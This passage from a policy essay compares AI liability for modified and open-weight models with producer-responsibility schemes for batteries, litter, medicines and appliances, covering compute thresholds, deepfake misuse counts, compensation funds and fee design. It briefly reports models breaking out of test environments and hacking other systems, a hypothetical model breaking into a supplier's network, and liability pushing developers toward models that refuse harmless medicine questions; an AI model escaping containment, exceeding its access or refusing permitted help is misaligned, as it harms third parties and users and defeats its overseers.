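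| Product Liability Directive | The hospital may become a manufacturer if the change was unforeseen and increased the risk | The hobbyist is exempt; the original developer answers only for defects present at release | The company probably becomes a manufacturer if the change was unforeseen and increased the risk |
| SB 1047 | The original developer keeps its duty of care | The original developer keeps its duty of care | The original developer keeps its duty of care |

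The hospital's summariser matters least to public safety, yet the hospital could face more legal duties than the hobbyist because it is a known organisation doing sensitive work. That is reasonable for protecting patients, since a summary that omits an allergy could kill someone and the hospital can best check its summaries against the notes.

The rules fit the version without safety training worst. Under the AI Act's compute test, the hobbyist has no duties. The original developer still has some, because its systemic-risk duties continue after release. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that providers cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that providers should consider smaller ones, and the removal of safeguards is among the easiest to predict. For a model without systemic risk, neither the developer nor the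 hobbyist would have such a duty.

The more capable version shows how arbitrary a compute threshold can be. If the company had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same capabilities, it would have become a provider with the full duties for systemic risk. Because its method was 40 times as efficient, it stays below the threshold, although its model is no safer.

Hacker and Holweg describe a further test in a draft of the guidelines. A modifier would also have become a provider if its own training compute, added to that of the original model, exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a firm added 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have made the firm a provider. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this test. Since the firm added less than a third of the original compute, it has no provider's duties under the compute criterion.

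### Should governments regulate modifiers directly?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung consider how governments could close these gaps. They think a modifier should have duties only if it has raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely enough to have done so, and if regulating it as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Those duties could include registering, testing the modified model, replacing safeguards it had weakened and reporting incidents. A regulator could also act against a dangerous derivative without going through the original developer.

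The difficulty is the number of modifiers. Most are small and pose little danger, and a rule that covered all of them would cost a start-up proportionately more than a large company. A regulator would also have trouble checking them. Some modifiers know too little about how the original developer trained the model to judge the effects of their changes, so a duty to test would have to come with a right to information, like the one battery treatment companies have.

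Governments could instead make the original developer prepare for modification. The developer could test the effects of risky fine-tuning before release and leave a safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer, for changes it expects others to make. For example, if a model came close to giving useful help with a biological weapon, the developer would treat it as though it already did, since modest fine-tuning might make it capable of doing so. The developer could also vet customers, limit how much they fine-tune and cut them off for breaking the rules, but those measures work only while it controls access. An open-weight developer can rely only on testing, buffers and documentation, and has to do most of that work before release.

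Developers cannot anticipate everything, and an anxious developer might also restrict harmless modifications. A third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and on courts applying ordinary liability law. This would keep the rules narrow, but courts usually act only after someone is harmed, and regulators would have no power to stop a dangerous modified model before then.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add duties for selected modifiers if those measures proved insufficient. This order makes sense because original developers are few and have most of the money and expertise. There is also little evidence for regulating modifiers widely. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, though they note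 that it is hard to prove a particular modification led to a harm and that reporters rarely ask which model someone used.

### Compute, foreseeability or risk?

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to evade and not catch too many people. Compute is easy to measure and catches few people, but it tracks risk badly. It best suits duties that depend on how much training someone did. A firm that used a third of the original compute probably also used a lot of new data, so it makes sense to ask for documentation of that data. But one that used a ten-thousandth may have removed every safeguard while having little to document.

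Foreseeability is more useful for deciding what an original developer should test than for deciding when its responsibility ends. Before release, a developer can list the modifications people are likely to make and try them. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method that can predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so the developer cannot promise that the model will stay safe, but it can find out how much work it takes to remove the safeguards. If courts use foreseeability to decide who remains responsible, the result may depend mainly on how broadly a court defines the modification, because almost any developer can foresee fine-tuning in general but almost none can foresee one particular person's dataset.

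Safety duties should be based on risk, because risk is what they are meant to reduce. But somebody has to assess the risk of each model, and the modifiers who most need assessing are the least likely to cooperate. Governments could make this easier by following the battery rule, which lists the operations that make someone a new producer. An AI law could list a few modifications that carry safety duties however much compute they use, such as deliberately removing safety training or adding training data on biological weapons. Anyone who made one of these modifications and published the resulting model would have to answer for it.

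Such a list would need exceptions and regular revision. Safety researchers remove safeguards to study how models behave without them, and they should be able to do so if they keep the weights private. The list would also not cover a hospital that weakened safeguards by accident. To help detect such accidents, the original developer could publish a set of harmful requests and the share that its own model refuses. The hospital could test its summariser on the same requests and, if it refused a smaller share, repair the fine-tuning or add a filter. This would cost far less than a full safety evaluation, and the hospital would not need to know how the original developer had trained the model.

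In all these cases, a modifier's new duties need not reduce the original developer's. A modifier can be responsible for removing a safeguard while the developer remains responsible for testing how easily it could be removed. If both contributed to the same harm, a court or regulator can divide the cost between them, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would allow.

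## Should developers pay when strangers misuse their models?

Rules about who must test a modified model do not settle who pays when someone uses it to hurt another person. The wrongdoer should pay, but may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. The cost then falls on the victim, the public or the developer. Producer responsibility has two close precedents, litter and unused medicines, where producers who have broken no rule pay for what users do with their products.

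### Cleaning up litter

The EU's Single-Use Plastics Directive of 2019 makes tobacco companies pay for sweeping up cigarette ends, most of which contain plastic filters. Article 8 puts a similar duty on producers of certain food containers, wrappers, drinks bottles, cups, light plastic bags, wet wipes and balloons. Member states had to apply the duty to tobacco by January 2023 and to most of the other products by the end of 2024.

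The Directive limits what producers owe. They pay only for cleaning that public authorities do or commission, so a volunteer group that clears a beach has no claim. The charge must be proportionate and no higher than the cost of an efficient service. To avoid disputes over individual streets, a government may fix the amounts for several years. Producers don't pay for wider damage, such as the death of a seabird that swallowed a bottle cap.

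Germany's environment agency collects the money in a national fund, which the government expected to raise up to €434 million a year. Producers pay by weight, at a rate that depends on how much each kind of litter costs the authorities. The first rates were €8.972 per kilogram for filtered tobacco products and €0.177 for food containers. Towns claim their share through a points system, without anyone having to find out who dropped a cigarette end or which company made it.

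The European Commission has until July 2027 to evaluate the Directive, so it is too early to know whether the charges reduce litter. Like other advance fees, they probably do little to change habits, because smokers pay the same price whether or not they litter.

### Keeping medicines out of the wrong hands

Medicines are a closer match for AI, because some people misuse them deliberately. EU law requires every member state to have a collection system for unused medicines but does not specify who pays for it. In France, Spain and Portugal, the pharmaceutical industry pays. A 2018 Washington State law makes drug manufacturers fund and run a take-back programme. Legislators there wanted to prevent overdoses as well as pollution, and noted that home medicine cabinets were the most common source of misused prescription drugs.

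The sums are small compared with drug sales. Alameda County in California adopted a similar rule in 2012, and manufacturers challenged it in court. They estimated that the rule would cost about $1.2 million a year to run, in a county where annual drug sales were roughly $965 million. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2014.

There is less evidence that take-back prevents misuse. *From Dispensed to Disposed* (Egan and colleagues, 2017) found that collection events and drop boxes in Kentucky took in less than 1% of the quantity of controlled drugs that pharmacies had dispensed. A returned pill may matter more than an average one, since it might otherwise have sat in a cupboard for years, but a programme this small cannot prevent most diversion to misuse.

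Take-back laws make drug manufacturers pay for a preventive service whether or not they are at fault, but don't make them compensate the families of people who overdose. American drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion over opioids after states and towns accused them of misleading marketing or of ignoring suspicious orders. The same division for AI would support a no-fault fee for services such as removing fake sexual images from the internet, but a victim who wanted damages from the developer would still have to show that it had done something wrong.

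### What people have done with released models

The clearest evidence of harm from open-weight derivatives concerns sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report finding almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants made to depict a particular real person, most of them on the model hub Civitai. The variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and 96% of them targeted women. Most were modifications of Stable Diffusion or of Flux, another image generator with public weights. Many had descriptions or labels that indicated sexual use.

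These figures count models and downloads rather than victims, and someone who downloaded a variant may have made only harmless pictures or thousands of abusive ones. Even so, researchers can identify the model the variants came from, and the variants' purpose is fairly obvious, which is more than researchers can establish for most misuse. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung had difficulty finding verifiable cases of harm from modified models, but that difficulty seems to apply much less to images.

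The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed about two-thirds of them in the most serious legal category. In a study that UNICEF published in February 2026, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Neither count shows which models the offenders used. The charity's analysts have reported that offenders fine-tune freely available models, so open-weight models account for some of this material, but nobody knows how much.

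Hosted models also produce such images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the model built into the social network X, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. X then restricted the feature, but nobody could do the same for the variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

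### The case for making the developer pay

Given these counts, no developer of an image generator could credibly be surprised that people use its weights to make sexual pictures of women they know. Foreseeability is a weak test when it means only that someone will do something bad with a general-purpose model, but here researchers have documented the kind of misuse, its usual targets and the sites that distribute the tools.

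Developers also know things that victims cannot, such as what went into the training data. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 verified images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that supplied training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. A developer who trains on such data without checking it has made its own mistake before any stranger misuses the model.

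Ability to pay is another reason to make someone other than the victim pay for misuse. A large company can spread the cost over its customers, while a teenager whose classmates have circulated a fake picture has to bear it alone. But that someone need not be the developer, because a social network that carried the picture may be richer, and a university laboratory that released the model may have no income from it.

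Liability should also change what developers do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the sponsors of this federal bill on product liability for AI expect it to make companies design for safety from the start instead of rushing products to market. Liability can have that effect only if the developer has a precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid. The developer of an image model has one, since it can check its training data before release. A developer whose chat model helped someone write a more convincing begging letter may have no precaution except making the model worse at writing letters.

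### The wrongdoer's choice

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability (liability without fault), the developer would owe the victim the money. Ramakrishnan thinks almost every court would refuse to hold the developer liable, and a school that had taught the thief would surely owe nothing. American courts have likewise held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

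A criminal's decision does not always excuse the person who made the crime possible, though. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case in which the court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. Anthrax is exceptionally dangerous and has few ordinary uses. Most language models are closer to the programming course, but a derivative whose only function is to undress a named woman is closer to anthrax. However, the original developer released the general model, and a stranger made the derivative.

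A developer also captures only part of the benefit of a generally useful model, so it will hold back too much if it has to pay for all the harm. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine. A developer that owes damages whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm has a strong incentive to make the model refuse, although most people who ask want to avoid poisoning themselves. The imbalance is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer gives them away and other people get nearly all the benefit.

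Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, would correct the imbalance with subsidies for beneficial kinds of development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with the question about medicine, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still gain by refusing to answer. Only a payment tied to particular answers in particular circumstances would offset the fear of a lawsuit, and no government could administer that. The reply is convincing for individual answers but weaker for the decision to release weights at all, which a government could reward with a single grant.

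Some people in the industry go further and say that only applications, never the underlying models, should create liability. Ramakrishnan rejects this too and defends ordinary negligence law, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. This lets courts weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. If a university obtains a model's weights, fine-tunes them carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient, the university may owe damages, but the developer should not unless it had some reason to expect carelessness.

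Negligence seems the best of these rules when the injury is serious and the developer can be identified. It does little for the victim of a deepfake, who would have to hire experts to prove which model made the image and that its developer was careless. If the case cost, say, $100,000 and the damages were $50,000, nobody would sue.

### Can liability discourage safety testing?

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that both negligence and strict liability can discourage developers from testing their models for dangerous uses. If someone is later harmed, the test records may help prove that the model could have caused the harm. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that never ran the test has no such records to hand over. Makers of toxic chemicals have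 faced the same temptation not to test for decades.

The incentive is worse for released models. A developer that hosts its model may be able to tell from its logs which account was used to plan a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, a victim will often be unable to prove that the attacker used that model. Publishing the weights, the more dangerous method of release, therefore makes it harder to win a case against the developer. Under negligence law, a court could at least count the decision to publish against a developer that had no good reason for it. Under strict liability, the developer's reasons would not matter, so nothing would offset the advantage it gains when misuse is harder to trace.

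Testing also protects a developer, since it is good evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks lawyers may still advise developers against searching too thoroughly for risks. The article draws on experience with chemicals and other dangerous products and does not measure the effect among AI companies, so nobody can say how much liability would reduce testing.

Legislators could penalize developers that fail to investigate or record the harm their models do. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability, which Tsalidis drafted, would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look for harm or to hire independent investigators, and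 personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. These measures would help, but they take effect only if a victim wins a case, which is less likely when the developer has no records.

Others would protect developers in return for openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines critical harms to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, according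 to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The Illinois exchange serves the public poorly. Publishing a protocol is a small burden for a large developer, and in return a hundred bereaved families would lose any claim based on ordinary carelessness. A better answer is to require testing whatever the liability rule is, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. A company cannot easily choose not to learn its model's risks if a regulator can order the test. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion and calls for independent parties with legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

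### Whose actions would the new bills cover?

In December 2026 three members of the US House circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The rule responds to a new kind of accident. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems.

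If the SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers only what is "unintended", as described, it would leave out most deliberate misuse of released models. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague intends the result, so the rule would not apply. It would apply if a company ran a model to tidy its database and the model broke into a supplier's network, because neither the company nor the developer wanted that. Other cases fall in between, such as a fraudster whose model goes on to attack a hospital the fraudster had never heard of. The final text would have to specify whose intention counts, and whether the original developer remains liable when the model that acted was somebody else's derivative.

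This is a sensible place to start, because when a model does something nobody asked for, no wrongdoer stands between the developer and the victim, as when a battery catches fire in a hallway. But the draft has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

Other proposals are further from agreement. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants both users and makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse.

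Another model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), has the broadest rule on open weights. A frontier developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or any derivative of it, caused within five years of release. Catastrophes include at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Model hubs, businesses that build on the model and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

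Unlike the same organisation's product liability bill, this one has no exception for substantial alterations. A developer would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe caused by a derivative of its model, even one that a stranger had deliberately made more dangerous. The drafters justify this by classing frontier AI with activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally applied this category to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. A legislature can override the courts, but it would still have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided presumably qualifies, but one that only finds flaws in software is a less clear case because defenders need the same ability.

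The bill would also miss nearly all the misuse that researchers have documented. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than Stable Diffusion required, and tens of thousands of deepfakes do not meet its definition of a catastrophe.

### When the damages exceed the company

Strict liability is also weaker for catastrophes because no company can lose more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster. Better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance. The best cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% chance.

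Moving from the basic precautions to the better ones costs $40 million. It reduces the expected harm by 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, so society would want the developer to do it. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss falls by just 0.5% of that, or $25 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend the $40 million. It would have even less reason to take the best precautions, which cost another $150 million and reduce its own expected loss by $20 million.

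A negligence rule may work better when a developer could not afford to pay the damages. If taking the best precautions frees it from all liability, it has a reason to pay for them. But courts must be able to recognise good precautions, which is hard when experts disagree and many of them have worked for the companies concerned. Battery law deals with the risk of insolvency more directly, by requiring a financial guarantee before a producer may sell. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill has no such requirement, so victims might win a judgment that a bankrupt company could not pay.

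### A fund that all developers pay into

Victims could claim from a fund that all developers pay into, instead of suing one developer. Whether this works depends on how large and how frequent the harms are, as two sets of invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose that misuse of released models causes 1,000 harms a year and each costs $50,000 to put right. The total is:

1,000 × $50,000 = $50 million a year

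Ten developers could cover this with $5 million each. If the harms happened independently of one another, there would be between about 940 and 1,060 of them in 19 years out of 20, costing $47 million to $53 million. The fund could then set its fees in advance, as Germany does for litter.

Now suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single harm that costs $100 billion. The average is:

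$100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million a year

That is only twice as much as before, and the developers could afford it. But after 20 years the fund would hold $2 billion plus interest, enough to pay for about 2% of the damage if the disaster happened then. Without interest, saving the full amount would take a thousand years. An insurer handles a rare loss by pooling it with many unrelated ones, such as fires in different towns. But there are only a few frontier developers, they use similar methods, and a flaw in one model may exist in the others.

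Real misuse is less steady than in the first set of numbers. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated videos rose more than 250-fold in a year, and a fund that had fixed its fees in 2024 would have run short. A fund would need to reset its fees often and hold a reserve.

For frequent harms, a big advantage of a fund is that nobody has to identify which model was used. American courts have occasionally allowed people to recover damages without identifying who made the product that harmed them. Many companies made DES, a drug that doctors once gave to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could rarely discover whose pills their mothers had taken, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. That was fair because the pills were essentially identical, which AI models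 are not.

A closer precedent is the compensation body that every EU country must have for people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. Britain has a similar system, which motor insurers fund through a levy, passing the cost on to drivers. Victims get paid without having to find the driver responsible, and if the driver is found, the body can try to recover the money. An AI fund could likewise pay victims promptly, then pursue the person who misused the model and any developer whose carelessness contributed. If the fund couldn't pursue careless developers, a developer could save money on safety while its competitors shared the cost of compensating victims.

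Someone would have to decide which claims qualify. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines from a fund supported by a tax of 75 cents per dose on most vaccines, and more on those that protect against several diseases. Ramakrishnan cites research that credits manufacturers' protection from lawsuits with reviving the vaccine market. The programme assesses claims using a published table of injuries and how soon each must appear. A similar table for AI could include sexual deepfakes of real people, which an assessor can recognise without knowing which model made them. It could hardly include ordinary fraud, because a convincing email looks much the same whether or not the fraudster used AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government scheme for injuries should cover only those caused by AI, and for fraud that seems right.

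Large harms need a different arrangement. American nuclear power stations carry their own insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor operator must contribute to the damages, up to about $16 billion in total. Congress decides what to do about any damages above that. AI developers could similarly agree to share the damages after a disaster, which would give each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety. With a $16 billion limit, they would cover less than a fifth of the hypothetical $100 billion disaster, and the government would have to pay the rest or leave victims without it. Private insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. By late 2025 several American insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

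### Which harms resemble litter?

Litter suits a no-fault charge because people drop it constantly, each piece costs little, the person who dropped it has usually gone, and a public body already cleans it up. The table shows which of these features the main kinds of harm from released models share.

| Harm or cost | How far it resembles litter | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and removing sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | Closely: the work is routine and most offenders are untraceable | All developers of models that can make such images, through a fund |
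| Advice and counselling for the people depicted | Fairly closely: organisations already provide it at a known cost | The same fund |
| Damages for the injury itself | Little: the injury is personal and someone chose to inflict it | The wrongdoer, and the developer if it was careless; a fund could pay a modest sum at once |
| Ordinary fraud | Partly: it is frequent, but nobody can tell how much of it a released model caused | The wrongdoer; developers could help to fund research and warnings |
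| A model's unintended attack on a third party | Little: it resembles a defective product | The developer, or whoever ran or modified the model if they caused the fault |
| A catastrophe | Not at all: it is rare and larger than any developer or fund | A careless developer as far as it can, then the whole industry, then the government |

The Internet Watch Foundation is a small-scale version of the arrangement in the first row. It gets most of its income from internet companies, which join voluntarily and pay membership fees according to their size. A law could require developers of open image generators to help fund such work and, like the litter rules, limit the charge to what an efficient service costs. The fee would not depend on whether a developer had behaved badly, so it would give developers little reason to avoid testing.

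Street cleaning removes litter, but a fee on developers would not undo the harm done by a picture, which may reappear for years and leave the person in it never feeling safe from it. Paying the fee should therefore not give developers immunity. A tobacco company that pays for street cleaning can still be sued over its marketing, and a developer that ignored abuse images in its training data should still face lawsuits from the people its model was used against.

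Payment afterwards is the wrong tool to rely on for catastrophes. If a released model helped someone kill thousands of people, the developer's assets would cover only a fraction of the loss, and the people with the strongest claims would be dead. Governments would have to act before release, by requiring tests and deciding which results are bad enough to keep the weights private. Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 for building on liability law because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but has since reversed that view and now writes that they are emerging.

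## Do duties after release lead to safer design before it?

Governments hoped that making producers pay for waste would also lead them to design better products. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that has to deal with misuse after release would have an incentive to train models that are harder to misuse. This matters most for open weights, because developers can't recall them once they are released. But the evidence that waste policy improved design is weaker than this reasoning suggests, largely because most producers share the cost of waste instead of each paying for their own products.

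### What a shared bill does to the incentive

Suppose producers sell *N* fridges a year, and one of them has a market share of *s*. Its engineers find a change that cuts the cost of treating each of its fridges by *c*, so total costs fall by *s* × *N* × *c*. The PRO charges the same flat fee for every fridge, so it spreads the saving over all *N* of them. The fee falls by:

*s* × *N* × *c* ÷ *N* = *s* × *c*

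With a 5% market share and a saving of €2, the producer pays €0.10 less per fridge, and its competitors get the other €1.90. If the redesign costs €0.50, the producer loses €0.40 on every fridge it sells. Under a flat fee, this redesign is profitable only for a producer with more than a quarter of the market. If the PRO charged each producer the true cost of treating its own fridges, the producer would save the full €2 and gain €1.50 per fridge after paying for the redesign.

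The delay between sale and disposal weakens the incentive further. The OECD's *Design for Environment Incentives from Extended Producer Responsibility* (2015) explains that most PROs for durable goods use each year's fees to treat the products people throw away that year. A fridge designed to be easier to recycle may not reach a recycling plant for ten years or more, and it doesn't reduce recycling costs until then.

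The fees are also often too small to matter. Belgium's PRO for electronics charged €2 for a laptop in 2002 but only €0.05 in 2013, partly because recycling had become more efficient. By then, a laptop that cost nothing to recycle would have saved its maker five cents at most. And a company that sells the same phone worldwide is unlikely to redesign it because of one country's fee.

### Why few producers pay only for their own waste

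Under individual responsibility, each producer pays to handle its own discarded products and keeps whatever it saves by improving them. Companies such as Electrolux, HP and Sony have supported the idea, but few such schemes exist. Collecting all brands together is cheaper, and households don't want to take a Sony television to one place and a Samsung to another. Governments also like that collective schemes cover the products of bankrupt firms.

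The Netherlands tried a version of individual responsibility for computers and other IT equipment. Workers sorted the waste by brand, and each producer paid the actual cost of recycling its own products. Walls (2006), in *EPR Policies and Product Design*, reports that the scheme dropped this method in 2003 because it cost too much. Walls found no documented design changes from the Dutch programme.

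Cheaper methods exist, such as Washington State's periodic sampling of electronic waste to work out each brand's share of the costs. But this sampling measures how much waste a brand produces, not how hard the waste is to treat. If every brand pays the same rate, a producer that makes its computers easier to dismantle still shares most of the benefit with its competitors.

### Do modulated fees work?

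With modulated fees, producers stay in a collective scheme, but the producer responsibility organisation (PRO) charges them less for designs that are easier or safer to deal with after use. In Belgium in 2013, for example, the fee was €2.70 for an optical smoke detector and €30 for an ionic one, which may be radioactive when thrown away. That difference is large enough for anyone choosing between the two designs to notice.

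Other differences are much smaller. In 2015, one French PRO charged €0.02 instead of €0.01 for a mobile phone that did not work with a standard charger. That doubled the fee, but no manufacturer would redesign a phone to save a cent. A small difference can still prompt a redesign when the change is cheap. The OECD cites research on special fasteners that cut the time to take apart a flat-screen television by 70%, saving between €0.07 and €0.91 per set, depending on wages.

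Somebody has to decide which designs deserve a lower fee. Producers usually run the PRO, and those with worse products have a reason to block modulated fees, so the OECD wants public authorities to promote and monitor these fees. Its later paper, *Modulated fees for Extended Producer Responsibility schemes (EPR)*, adds that they give producers a stronger reason to change designs but make the system more complex.

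The best evidence that such fees can affect decisions comes from an experiment in *Testing Eco-Modulation Policy Incentives* (Erdmann and Walkowitz, 2025). The researchers asked 377 people with management experience in industry to choose one of nine product designs, which combined three levels of sustainability with three weights. More sustainable designs earned the participant less money. The researchers paid out the profits and bought more carbon certificates when people chose more sustainable designs, so the choices had real consequences.

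Erdmann and Walkowitz assigned each participant to one of five fee systems. The middle column of the table shows how much more a participant earned from the least sustainable design than from the most sustainable one of the same weight.

| Fee system | Extra profit from the least sustainable design | Average sustainability chosen (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | €4 | 2.05 |
| Fee by weight | €4 | 2.01 |
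| Lower fee as a bonus for the most sustainable design | €1 | 2.72 |
| Higher fee as a penalty for the other designs | €1 | 2.65 |
| A different fee for each level of sustainability | €0 | 2.60 |

The weight-based fee, the most common kind in practice, led people to choose lighter products but not more sustainable ones. All three modulated fees led to clearly better designs. They did not differ significantly from each other, even though one was a simple bonus and another removed the whole financial disadvantage of the best design.

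When there was no fee, participants in the experiment who cared more about nature chose more sustainable designs. The bonus weakened that link, and a separate fee for each level of sustainability eliminated it. Some participants may have felt that they had done enough by paying the fee.

Erdmann and Walkowitz think their estimates are conservative, partly because some real schemes vary their fees by up to 100%. But the incentive in the experiment was large compared with most real ones. The best design cut the fee by €3, when the average profit was €7. Their figures for real markets suggest that a €100 product might carry a €2 fee and earn a profit of €8, so a 30% discount on the fee would save €0.60. The experiment therefore shows that managers respond to a large enough difference in fees, but they may not respond to the smaller differences most PROs offer.

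Reports from existing schemes are less encouraging. France has used modulated fees longer than most countries, but Heffernan (2023) reports in *Lessons from France* that speakers at a webinar held by GAIA, which campaigns against waste incineration, said the country's packaging fees had not had the desired effect. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, and some of the speakers campaign for stronger rules. *Restoring the incentives for eco-design in extended producer responsibility* (2023) says that EPR's incentives for better design have "largely been muted or undetectable", and recommends treating modulated fees as an experiment for now.

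### Have producers redesigned anything?

Packaging has become lighter, as one would expect from weight-based fees. A producer that uses less aluminium pays less whatever its competitors do, so the shared bill does not weaken this incentive. The OECD reports that a typical European 330 ml drinks can weighed 15.8 grams in 2000 and 13.1 grams in 2010. But lighter cans also save metal and fuel, so drinks companies had good reasons to make them even without the fees. Erdmann and Walkowitz cite research on 25 European countries which found that EPR fees had reduced packaging waste by a small but statistically significant amount.

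For more complicated products, the most favourable evidence comes from interviews. Tojo (2004), in *Extended Producer Responsibility as a Driver for Design Change*, studied 21 manufacturers of cars and electronics in Japan and Sweden. All said that EPR laws had influenced their efforts to make products less harmful, even though nearly all the relevant laws had yet to take effect at the time of the interviews in 2000 and 2001. Companies with more control over recycling tended to go further, for example by designing parts for reuse. Some manufacturers feared that collective recycling would treat their improved products the same as everyone else's.

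Walls is more sceptical and, according to the OECD, found that most of the design changes credited to EPR for electronics were well under way before the laws began. This does not settle the disagreement, because a company may change its product early in response to an expected law, rising metal prices or pressure from customers, and the date of the change does not show which. Tojo's interviews help to separate these explanations, but they depend on what companies' environmental staff said about their employers' motives. According to case studies that the OECD reviews, EPR contributes to better design but seldom prompts it.

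Japan's recycling law for household appliances is probably the best-known success. Since 2001, manufacturers and importers have had to take back and recycle the appliances they themselves made or imported, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Law For Recycling of Specified Kinds of Home Appliances*. *Japan's Home Appliance Recycling Law* (Hosoda, 2006) lists better environmental design among the law's objectives. J4CE, a Japanese partnership between government and business, reports in *リサイクル技術開発・環境配慮設計によるマテリアルリサイクル率向上* that the share of material recycled rose between 2001 and 2019 from 56% to 91% for washing machines and from 59% to 80% for fridges. It also reports that manufacturers used fewer screws and marked the materials in their products.

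These are the industry's own figures, and better recycling plants could explain much of the rise. Tube televisions are a rough comparison, because manufacturers had stopped redesigning them. Their recycling rate fell from 73% to 71% over the same period. That fits the view that design matters, but demand for the glass from old tubes was also falling.

Japan's system is not purely one of individual responsibility either. The OECD considers it closer to a collective scheme, with two competing organisations that each treat several brands. Unlike in other schemes, the same companies make and recycle appliances. Sharp, Sony and Mitsubishi Electric have sent their designers to visit recycling plants and trained them in recycling. A designer who has watched someone struggle with a hidden screw may leave it out of the next product, whether or not that lowers the company's fee.

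*Recycling Standards, Green Inventions, and Spillover* (2025) estimates that a Californian law on electronic waste increased environmental patents by nearly 14% among affected firms in California and by nearly 8% among those in other states. The study counts patents rather than changes to products, and it measures the effect of the whole law rather than of a particular kind of fee. It also estimates that the Californian firms' non-environmental patents rose by nearly 41%. Work on recycling may have led to other inventions, but such a large increase could also mean that something besides the law was helping these firms.

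### Sharing the bill for AI misuse

The fridge makers' problem would also arise in a fund that AI developers pay into. Suppose ten developers of image models share equally the cost of removing sexual deepfakes. One of them spends $2 million on checking its training images, which saves the fund $10 million. Its own contribution falls by only $1 million, so it loses $1 million overall. A developer that paid 40% of the fund's costs would save $4 million and so would have a reason to check its images. Flat fees are therefore less harmful in a market with a few large developers than in one with many small ones.

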